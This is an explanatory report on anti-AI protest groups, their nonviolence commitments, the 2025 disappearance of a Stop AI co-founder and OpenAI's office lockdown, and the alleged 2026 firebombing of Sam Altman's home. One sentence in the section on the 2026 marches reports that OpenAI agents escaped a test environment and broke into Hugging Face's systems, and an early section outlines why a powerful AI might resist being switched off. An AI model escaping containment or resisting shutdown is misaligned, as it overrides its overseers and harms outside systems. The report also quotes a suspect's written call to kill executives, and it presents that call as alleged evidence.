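# Threats, sabotage fears and nonviolence norms in anti-AI activism

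## The groups that oppose AI development and how they campaign

Anti-AI activism is organized opposition to building or deploying artificial intelligence. Its present form dates from 2023, when the first groups formed to demand a halt to the most advanced systems. It now includes people who fear for their jobs, people who oppose a nearby data center, and people who think AI may kill everyone. Most of them march, petition and lobby, while some block doors and accept arrest. Since late 2025, a very small number have gone further or face accusations that they did. According to *Pull the plug*, a Guardian report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, an attacker threw a petrol bomb in April 2026 at the house of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The same month, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician, apparently over data-center plans. The main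 campaign groups have all declared themselves nonviolent.

### Why some people expect superintelligence to kill everyone

No company has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, but several are trying. People who expect it to kill humans argue that it could do so without hating anyone. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding some behavior and penalizing other behavior, rather than writing in their aims line by line, and have no reliable way to check what aims the training produced. If the aims are slightly wrong, engineers can correct a weak system, but it may be too late to correct one that can out-plan them, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. Morgan (2026), a profile of San Francisco's activists, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration,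 in which an AI ordered to make as many paperclips as possible does so even if that means eliminating humans.

The potential speed of AI progress makes this worse. Once AI does AI research better than people do, each generation of systems could help build the next, and AI might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. There is also no safe way to test such a system first. Stop AI, a San Francisco group, argues in its written proposal that nobody should build one because no experiment could ever show that it will stay safe forever. That is a very demanding standard, since no experiment could show this about a bridge either, and a reader can accept the rest of the argument without it. People who think the safety problem is hard but solvable will want a pause, while those who think it is unsolvable will want a permanent ban.

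Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to lead to a very bad outcome. PauseAI's *FAQ* lists estimates from AI safety researchers that range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a median of 5% and a mean of around 14%. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, warns that either group's estimates may be biased in the direction its choice of career would suggest. In remarks published by PauseAI (2026), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said most experts put the chance of extinction at 10% to 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. His figure may be higher partly because it assumes that superintelligence is built. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also expressed concern, signing a 2023 statement that ranked extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

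The belief that superintelligence would kill everyone limits what campaigners can settle for. Residents who object to a data center win if the developer goes elsewhere, and illustrators who object to AI firms copying their work might accept a law or a license fee. But *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from the campaigners behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. People who believe this see little value in a ban in one country, so the campaigners ask for an international treaty. The belief also makes ordinary personal consequences seem minor. Stop AI's proposal says that criminal records will not matter if everybody is dead. For that reason its members were ready to face arrest, though in the next lines they promised never to turn violent. Critics of the movement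 worry about listeners who accept the belief but disregard the commitment to nonviolence.

### What the words for tactics mean

Direct action is protest that tries to obstruct an activity, for example by blocking a door, instead of asking others to stop it. Civil disobedience is breaking the law openly and nonviolently for a political purpose, and accepting arrest. A sit-in that blocks a company's entrance is usually both. Interrupting a corporate dinner is direct action but may be legal. A hunger strike on the sidewalk is neither direct action nor civil disobedience.

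Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, buildings or infrastructure to stop or slow an activity. Unlike people who practice civil disobedience, saboteurs generally try not to get caught, though they may later claim the act under a group's name. Far-left or anarchist groups protesting over the climate and AI claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany in the year before October 2026. A threat is a statement or gesture that tells someone to expect harm, whether or not the person who makes it ever acts.

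Everyone applies the word "violence" to force that injures or kills people, or aims to, but people dispute whether it covers damage to property. Mauro Lubrano, who studies terrorism and political violence at Leiden University, predicted in the Guardian report that "anti-AI violence" would become more prominent. His example was vandalism in September 2026, when someone smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti about burning data centers. Others use the word only for harm to people and consider a broken window a different kind of crime. A group's promise of nonviolence therefore covers more or less depending on which meaning its members have in mind. Throwing a petrol bomb at somebody's house is violence under either definition, but where the definitions differ, it is safest to name the act.

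### The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI

The movement's common starting point is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the MIT researcher Max Tegmark. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It gathered 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories did not pause. In 2025 the Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, came with a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development. The statement had 100,000 signatures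 about a month later, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The Institute is also PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

PauseAI took its name from the 2023 letter. Joep Meindertsma, who had put his job on hold because he was worried about AI, founded it in Utrecht in May of that year. Its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and by October 2026 it was a confederation of groups in 17 countries. Its central demand is a treaty among all members of the United Nations that would ban training general-purpose AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety is guaranteed and they are under strong democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). PauseAI set the threshold at a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10^25 arithmetic operations of training, or expected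 abilities beyond GPT-4's. An international agency modeled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would approve large training runs. Inspectors would look for secret runs by tracking AI chips, monitoring energy use and encouraging whistleblowers. Narrow tools, such as software that spots cancer in scans, would stay legal.

PauseAI lobbies politicians, hands out flyers and holds lawful demonstrations. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law, which rules out civil disobedience. Maxime Fournes, the deep-learning engineer who runs the international organization, explains the ban by calling direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to turn the public against the cause and let AI companies dismiss campaigners as criminals.

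PauseAI US is a separate nonprofit led by Holly Elmore, who has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology. It wants a similar treaty and, until there is one, federal and state safeguards. It puts much of its effort into lobbying lawmakers, and reports 194 meetings with them and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. Around the start of September 2026, the international organization broke with the leadership of PauseAI US in a statement titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. Elmore holds that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and she criticizes individuals harshly in public. PauseAI said that attacks on people's character do not fit its commitment to nonviolence, though nobody had hurt anyone. Some commenters on the announcement called this reading of nonviolence so broad as to be absurd.

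### How Stop AI began

Stop AI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI over lawbreaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through the group. Reichstadter, almost twenty years older, had a long record of protest. In 2022 he held a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the Miami-Dade County mayor's offices, and two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. According to Morgan, the two men bonded over wanting to use civil resistance and direct action against AI companies, which PauseAI does not allow. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they were pushing for protest that would break the law. In 2024 Reichstadter came to San Francisco, and he and Kirchner founded Stop AI.

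Stop AI wants much more than a pause. In the 2025 version of its proposal, it asks governments to permanently ban general-purpose AI, destroy every existing model as capable as GPT-4, disband companies that only build such models, and outlaw all AI-generated images, video, audio and text. The group accepts that a fast phase-out could bring down infrastructure, but prefers that to extinction.

Stop AI's founders drew on other people's work to plan their campaign. They admired Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads, and cited research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth to argue that a peaceful campaign that engages 3.5% of a population very often succeeds. Chenoweth studied campaigns to overthrow governments, not to change one policy, and 3.5% of Americans is about 12 million people. Stop AI also planned to barricade the entrances of AI offices and data centers repeatedly,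 which would take far fewer people. It called a sit-in at OpenAI's gate for October 21, 2024. One of the organizers wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group refuses to work with any activist whose plans are not peaceful.

Protests at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025 led to criminal charges against Reichstadter and another member of Stop AI. The group said openly that its members would stand trial for nonviolently blocking the front door, and it wanted a jury to hear about the extinction threat. That November, a defense investigator walked onstage at a public event in San Francisco and served Altman with a subpoena. In early December, Reichstadter was booked into the county jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI, and in February 2026 he was still awaiting trial over the earlier protests. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI's leadership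 council, was jailed in August 2026 for blocking OpenAI's entrance. The Guardian believed she was the first anti-AI protester jailed for direct action, which is correct only if Reichstadter's earlier booking is excluded.

By then neither founder belonged to the group. Reichstadter had left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, though Stop AI says it removed him. The next month he began a 30-day hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic, another leading AI company. The group expelled Kirchner that November. Its leaders have since talked less about doom. Matthew Hall, whom members elected leader in the fall of 2025, thinks that people who get too scared shut down, and Kaufmyn describes a "big tent" that also covers surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Members of Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement that began in Britain, have been mentoring the group's leaders.

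### Pull the Plug

The link to climate protest is even closer in London, where Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. By October 2026 it had about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Its stated aims are the mildest of any of the groups. Pull The Plug's *About Us* says "We are not against tech, nor are we anti-AI", and the group asks the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI.

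In the fall of 2026, members of Pull the Plug got into a function room at a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. Another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. The severity of a group's fears does not reliably predict how confrontational its methods are. PauseAI tells its members to obey the law even though it expects that superintelligence could end humanity. Pull the Plug disrupts dinners and other events in pursuit of a more modest goal, which is to give the public a say.

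### The marches of 2026

Even so, the two groups have marched together. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a crowd past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion assembly afterwards. PauseAI called it the largest protest specifically about AI, though earlier ones had been small, and its own London demonstration the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, but many of the marchers had come because of other concerns. Picture-book illustrators carried a flag accusing AI of theft, and data centers and their water use came up often.

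PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups jumped in the late summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. After that news, weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100. They reached 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

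The fall marches were larger, though it is hard to say by how much. Opponents of AI marched in San Francisco on November 14. A week later PauseAI UK marched in London, where people spoke to reporters about extinction and called for a moratorium on training the largest systems. Yeni Şafak reported hundreds of marchers, while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put the number at roughly 1,000. On December 5 Pull the Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters toward Downing Street, according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). They called for regulation and a pause in data-center building, and opponents of local data-center projects traveled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff to join them. Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK, none of which began as a campaign about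 AI, supported the march.

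## The Stop AI co-founder and the OpenAI lockdown

On November 21, 2025, a year before the fall marches, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a warning about an activist from Stop AI. No attack followed. The next day the group identified the activist as Sam Kirchner, its 27-year-old co-founder, whom it had expelled that week. Kirchner had disappeared by then, and his only public account was a post saying that he was no longer part of the group. The story therefore comes mostly from people who had just fallen out with him and were looking for him.

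### Kirchner before November 2025

Kirchner, a former electrical technician, moved from Seattle to the Bay Area to campaign against AI. He stayed in a homeless shelter for four months, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the article, has long criticized groups like Stop AI and thinks their talk of doom is dangerous. Her article is still useful because it collects Kirchner's public remarks and reprints most of what Stop AI later said about him.

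Kirchner said many times that he was committed to nonviolence, and his friends and allies say they believed him. His public actions were consistent with this. On February 22, 2025, he announced through a bullhorn that the group was about to lock the doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and he invited onlookers to join "this act of civil disobedience", according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed. Kirchner, Wynd Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter all faced misdemeanor charges over the group's protests.

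His language about the companies was much harsher than his tactics. On a podcast in October 2024, he said he wanted an aggressive prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people, and that he was willing to die for the cause. A reporter for KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026) recorded him making much the same demand about anyone who tries to build superintelligence, at a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters. Both times, he was asking for courts to punish people. Critics of the movement think such rhetoric helped radicalize him, but this is disputed.

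People close to him saw strain as well. He often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Kaufmyn could tell he was depressed and wanted to help him, but found him very guarded. Some allies thought him hotheaded and dogmatic. One of them had protested against nuclear weapons as a young woman and had become deeply depressed when people were indifferent. She sometimes urged him to take a breath and tone it down, since Stop AI would need mass support. After he vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, wrote that an early activist had gone through a mental health crisis. This was a colleague's impression, not a diagnosis. Ellen also begged other campaigners to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027.

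### The quarrel of November 16

Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, had led Stop AI only since October 28, 2025, and had joined that same year. Before joining, he had quit his job and begun living on the street to drop out of a system he thought bankrupt, and then turned to Catholicism. He told KALW that a priest had advised him to look for community, and he started going to political events, including Stop AI's. He and several others wanted less frightening messages than Kirchner did. Hall thinks the change made Kirchner feel betrayed and scared.

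The two sides clashed less than three weeks later, at a planning meeting on Sunday, November 16. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* summarized what Hall and Kaufmyn told The Atlantic about the meeting. By their account, Kirchner objected to the wording of some messages for an upcoming demonstration and became so upset that the meeting fell apart. He left saying he would carry out his own idea alone.

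That evening, Hall says, Kirchner confronted him and demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about what the money might pay for. According to Hall, Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where staff examined him for a concussion, and Hall later showed a reporter his discharge form. The form supports the claim that he needed medical attention, but the evidence that Kirchner hit him is Hall's word and Stop AI's report that Kirchner accepted responsibility when members met him later that day and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Reporters could not reach Kirchner for comment, and the assault remains an allegation.

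Accounts differ on what the money was for. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, reported that Kirchner had wanted to buy a weapon with it. The magazine attributed this to Stop AI, but the group's statement doesn't say so. Stop AI said that Kirchner's behavior and his remarks renouncing nonviolence made the victim afraid that he might get a weapon. Hall also described only a worry about how Kirchner would spend the money. City Journal's version suggests that Kirchner had announced a plan to arm himself, which nobody who was there has said.

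### The remark about nonviolence and the expulsion

On Monday morning Kirchner apologized to Hall but seemed torn. Hall said Kirchner was exasperated by how slowly the movement was going and no longer thought nonviolence was working. Hall believes Kirchner's exact words were that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

This remark did more than anything else to turn an internal quarrel into a security matter, and Hall is its only named witness. Goldman says Kirchner turned against nonviolence during the dispute, while Hall dates the remark to the following morning, when tempers had cooled somewhat. The later date makes it a little more worrying, since people say things in a fight that they don't mean. Even so, Kirchner named no target, weapon or plan. He could have meant that he was ready to hurt people, that he would turn to sabotage, or only that he was finished with Stop AI's methods.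 Hall had just come back from an emergency room and understandably took the first possibility seriously.

Stop AI kept Kirchner away from the funds and expelled him. The alleged assault on the group's leader was reason enough to expel him, since the group renounces violence. Hall and Kaufmyn say that members also called the San Francisco police at this point because they were worried about what Kirchner might do, and that nothing came of the call.

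For the next few days the group handled the matter privately. Members stayed in touch with Kirchner until the evening of Thursday, November 20. They did not think he was an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or could get one. This is in slight tension with their call to the police, though a person can think an attack unlikely and still want the authorities to know it is possible.

### November 21

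Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The group had invited reporters to the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. that day to hear him, Kaufmyn and Reichstadter speak before a hearing in their case. Weiss-Blatt found the invitation, which quoted Kirchner on his "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI from developing superintelligence. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter spoke to the press as planned.

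Kirchner did not appear at the hearing, so Judge Maria E. Evangelista issued a bench warrant for Kirchner's arrest. The warrant was for the missed hearing, not for the alleged assault or any threat to OpenAI. KQED confirmed the warrant, which is one of the few events in this account that do not depend on the word of Stop AI's members.

When he failed to turn up, members went to his apartment in Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. His bicycle and camping gear were gone, which suggested to his friends that he had gone camping. But he had left behind his laptop and phone, which could have been used to reach or trace him, five days after the alleged assault and on the morning he was due to defend the cause in court.

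The members called the police again and, for the first time that week, alerted security staff at the major American companies trying to build superintelligence. An outside advocate for reducing AI risk later wrote about also phoning AI companies to warn their security teams about Kirchner. The advocate called the episode the first credible threat of political violence made in the name of AI safety, and found it surprising because Stop AI had held to an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start.

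The record is least clear about what police were told that day. Morgan writes that a member of Stop AI called them out of caution to say that Kirchner could pose a threat to AI lab employees, and that this call led to the lockdown. City Journal describes a 911 call about a man making threats near one of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and adds that it was unclear whether the man was Kirchner. These may be two accounts of the same call, with some details misreported. If there were two calls, someone may have seen or heard a man near the offices, and nobody has publicly established who he was.

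OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Wired broke the story, and Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* quoted a message that an employee had posted on the company's internal Slack. According to the message, OpenAI had information that a Stop AI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been at its San Francisco sites before. Everyone who had blocked the company's doors had also been there.

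Later messages were calmer. A senior member of the global security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the company was taking measured precautions while it continued its assessment. The company told employees to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the OpenAI logo. Both instructions would make employees harder to identify on the street, which is sensible if the man they were worried about could be anywhere in the city. Together, the messages suggest that the company had received an alarming report about him but had seen no sign of him doing anything.

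### What people knew and what they feared

Wired did not name the activist, but Stop AI identified him as Kirchner in a public statement on November 22. The group disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said he had betrayed its core values. It was concerned that he might be a danger to himself or others, though it said it was unaware of any specific threat. It said it was publishing the statement to reach anyone else who might be affected.

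That last sentence is hard to square with what callers reportedly told the police. The warnings of those days differ a good deal in strength:

| Who gave the warning | How they described the danger | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI, in its public statement | Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees; the group knew of no specific threat | Techdirt |
| A member of Stop AI, to the police | Kirchner could pose a threat to people working at AI labs | Morgan |
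| OpenAI, to its staff | An activist had expressed interest in physically harming employees | Wilkins |
| Callers to the police, in one version | Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people" | Goldman |
| Callers to the police, in another version | Kirchner had threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill people at OpenAI | Futurism |
| San Francisco police, in an alert | Kirchner could be armed and dangerous | Techdirt |

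A threat to buy powerful weapons and murder people at a particular company is very specific, so if Kirchner made it to members of Stop AI, their statement was wrong. The Atlantic attributed a series of 911 calls to his fellow activists, which would mean that members told the police one thing and the public another. They may have softened the statement because Kirchner might read it, or one caller may have heard something from him that the people who wrote the statement had not.

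The claim may also have become more definite as people passed it on. A frightened person could say that someone might get a gun and might go to OpenAI, a dispatcher or an officer could write that down as a threat, and a reporter could then quote the record. In City Journal's version of the quarrel over money, too, a fear about what Kirchner might do became something he had tried to do. No recording or transcript of the calls has settled the matter, but a secondhand fear reported as a threat seems at least as likely as a direct threat.

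Stop AI itself announced the expulsion and the warnings, OpenAI's internal messages confirm the lockdown, and court records show the bench warrant. Beyond these established facts, the account consists of fears, some of them reasonable. Nobody has reported seeing Kirchner with a weapon, finding evidence that he tried to buy one, or seeing a message from him to OpenAI that threatened violence. When Wilkins wrote about the lockdown, it was not clear that Kirchner was the activist in OpenAI's warning. KQED reported two weeks later that the authorities believed the threats had come from him. They may be right, but the police have not made public what they based that belief on.

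### The search for Kirchner

The police and Kirchner's friends were soon looking for him. In early December the police were still searching and warning that he might be armed. Futurism reported that members of Stop AI did not think he was a danger to the public and were more afraid for his mental and physical health. Ellen wrote, "I hope he's alive." Members guessed that he was lying low, hurt and embarrassed.

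Hall, the alleged victim, searched the hills and alleys of the Bay Area for two and a half weeks. He told SFGATE, in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, that he feared anguish over AI would drive Kirchner to violence and that Kirchner would come to harm. The group also publicly asked Kirchner to let them know he was okay and told him that, as far as they knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". This gave him a reason to come home, which he may have badly needed if he knew that the police had called him dangerous.

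Others in the movement quickly distanced themselves from him. John Sherman, the host of the podcast on which Kirchner had said he was willing to die, publicly pleaded with him not to do anything violent. Sherman also deleted the episode, along with a documentary he had made with Stop AI, which had drawn about 60,000 views. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and said it had no affiliation with him or his organization. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI had organized a protest with Kirchner the year before. Both statements can be true if the protest came before Stop AI existed, but Kirchner had been closer to PauseAI than its denials suggest.

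Stop AI's lawyers had subpoenaed Altman, hoping his testimony would support a necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Members told SFGATE that they lost the subpoena because Kirchner missed the hearing at which it was to come up. Hall called this "a heavy blow". The court record only weakly supports their explanation. According to KQED, Judge Evangelista did address the subpoena on November 21, but she left the decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December. Altman's lawyers had been trying to have it thrown out anyway.

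Stop AI held its last public event of 2025, "A Vigil for Humanity", at San Francisco City Hall instead of outside an AI company. Members carried lanterns and prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of AI company employees, whose lives they called sacred even though they deeply disagreed with the work. A month earlier, Stop AI had warned these employees that one of its founders might try to harm them.

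Kirchner was still missing in late February 2026, when Morgan's article appeared, and on April 15, when Goldman wrote about the group. When Kaufmyn stood trial that year, a Gazetteer SF reporter asked about him at her press conference, and the outlet reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he vanished. Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and told Kirchner that the group was worried about him. She asked him to get in touch so that they could all learn from their mistakes and "fight this together". It is unclear whether anyone has found him since that spring.

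### How the alarm started

The people who knew Kirchner best were the first to raise the alarm. OpenAI knew him as one of the protesters who chained its doors shut. Hall and the others knew that he had allegedly beaten a colleague and said he was done with nonviolence, and outsiders had no obvious way to learn either fact unless the group reported it. Reporting it did the group some harm, since the news tied its name to a threat of murder weeks before several members expected to stand trial for peaceful protest. City Journal, which has little sympathy for Stop AI and described Kirchner as a would-be assassin, credited the group with publicizing his disappearance and alerting the police. Its writer thought the only thing missing for an assassination was a group of friends willing to ignore the warning signs.

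But they noticed late. One of the group's advisers later wrote of feeling responsible for not having seen that Kirchner could act out to this extent, despite earlier friction with him. When members first called the police, at the start of the week, they knew where he was and could report only an alleged assault and a disturbing remark. Nothing came of the call. By Friday they no longer knew where he was, and OpenAI locked down its offices that day.

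## The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home

Less than five months after that lockdown, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had a jug of kerosene. Prosecutors say that on April 10, 2026, he threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, then went to the company's offices and threatened to burn them down. They also say he had come from Texas to kill Altman. Nobody was hurt. The Indian Express reported that Moreno-Gama attended a community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says he was having a mental health crisis.

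### What prosecutors allege

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the attack. Villalobos, an FBI agent, swore it three days afterward to get an arrest warrant. A warrant requires probable cause, which is far less than proof, and Villalobos wrote that the complaint leaves out facts not needed to establish it. The complaint doesn't name the victim or his company, but Altman and OpenAI both confirmed that they were the targets, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

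Moreno-Gama lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston. The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that he traveled to San Francisco with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. Villalobos says that Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10. It started a fire on top of a driveway gate, and he fled. Surveillance cameras recorded the throw. Altman wrote that the device bounced off the house, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*. It may have hit the house before it reached the gate, but prosecutors describe a fire only on the gate. When the case first came to court, officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

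Moreno-Gama allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, around 5 a.m. and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The complaint gives his statement only "in sum and substance", so his exact words are not public. Police arrested him there and, according to Villalobos, found incendiary devices, the kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

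The first part was titled "Your Last Warning", followed by Moreno-Gama's name. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama wrote in it that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman, and listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. He also wrote that since he was going to advocate that others kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". The second part dealt with "our impending extinction". The third was a letter addressed to Altman "if you make it", telling him to treat his survival as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas the same day.

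Matt Cobo, the FBI's acting head in San Francisco, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious" at a press conference, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). If the allegations are accurate, it's hard to dispute that the suspect planned it, since he had traveled from another state, written a letter to his victim and drawn up a list of other people. The list also makes the case more serious than an attack on one famous man, because he seems to have wanted readers to attack the others.

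### What he had said and written before

Three months earlier, Moreno-Gama had given an interview about political violence to Andy Mills, who hosts a podcast about AI. Mills was working on a story on the subject, and his team had noticed anonymous posts on Stop AI's Discord server that raised the possibility of using violence. The person who wrote them agreed to talk, and Mills called him "Discord Dan". After police named their suspect in April, Mills recognized him as Dan and released the conversation as The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026).

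Moreno-Gama told Mills that he had spent much of his childhood online, arguing in YouTube comment sections. His politics moved from the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, mostly because of what he watched. ChatGPT came out when he was in his second year of high school, and he was delighted that he could cheat with it. He then grew curious about how it worked and found videos by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Moreno-Gama said he hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, but he never saw anyone properly refute the main arguments.

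He talked about it so much that his mother suggested he join an organization. He said he joined PauseAI in 2024, though PauseAI says he only posted on its open Discord server and was never a formal member. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack. Many peaceful campaigners would express the same views he did. He did not call himself an anti-AI activist, since he objected to general intelligence and not to every use of AI. He said most people wouldn't cross a bridge if engineers gave it a 25% chance of collapsing, and he thought the public would also reject the AI companies' gamble if they could vote on it. He suggested a cap or moratorium on new data centers.

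His writing was darker. *A Eulogy for Man*, an essay by morenogama on a Substack newsletter under his name, opens by mourning humanity in advance and imagines "digital life consuming the cosmos". On PauseAI's server he used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* quotes posts in which he called AI development "a race to the grave" and wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Campaigners also write things like that last sentence to get people to a march, though it sounds like a warning to readers who know about the attack.

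The phrase "Luigi-ing" drew the most attention. It refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. A gunman shot Thompson on a Manhattan sidewalk in December 2024, and some people online celebrated the suspect as an avenger of patients whose claims insurers had refused. To "Luigi" an executive means to kill one. CNN's Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Moreno-Gama discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the podcast's hosts. In the recorded interview, Mills raised the subject, saying that his producer had mentioned a post about doing this to some tech CEOs. Moreno-Gama replied that nobody should take it too literally, that people say such things all the time, and that he would rather be provocative than promote violence.

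Earlier in the interview, Mills had asked what people should be willing to do if lawmakers would not regulate the technology. Moreno-Gama said people needed to exhaust peaceful means before even considering violence. Mills then asked whether, if the industry kept going as it was, people would have to stop human extinction by whatever means necessary. Moreno-Gama paused and said "no comment". After the exchange about "Luigi-ing", Mills asked whether it would be wise for someone to kill Altman. Moreno-Gama said no, because the people in charge had unlimited resources and one person could not have much effect. He said it was "not practical" and "not worth it".

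Moreno-Gama gave only practical reasons against killing and never said that it would be wrong, though Mills had invited a practical answer by asking whether it would be wise. Someone who holds back because one attacker can't achieve much may change his mind if he decides that others will follow him. Moreno-Gama's line about leading by example suggests that he may have come to think so, although his lawyer attributes his actions to illness. Still, nobody could have predicted an attack from the interview alone, because many people refuse to rule out violence in an extreme hypothetical and very few of them ever hurt anyone.

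### The state and federal charges

San Francisco's district attorney and the federal government are prosecuting the suspect separately. The state case has 11 counts, eight of them over the attack on the home, and the federal complaint has two.

| Court | Place | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| California | Altman's home | Attempted murder (two counts); attempted arson; arson of a gate; possession of an incendiary device; possession of a destructive device in a public place; possession of a destructive device with intent to injure; exploding or igniting a destructive device with intent to murder |
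| California | OpenAI's headquarters | Attempted criminal threats; possession of a flammable substance; attempted arson of an occupied building |
| Federal | Both | Attempted damage or destruction of property by means of explosives; possession of an unregistered firearm |

The two counts of attempted murder concern Altman and a security guard at his home. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. The federal property charge carries five to 20 years, and the firearm charge up to 10. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm, so the firearm charge covers the Molotov cocktail whether or not the defendant also had a gun.

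US Attorney Craig Missakian said that authorities would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or to coerce officials, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Several reports said simply that prosecutors would treat it as domestic terrorism. The Associated Press, for example, quoted Missakian as saying that authorities "will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". Neither federal charge is a terrorism offense.

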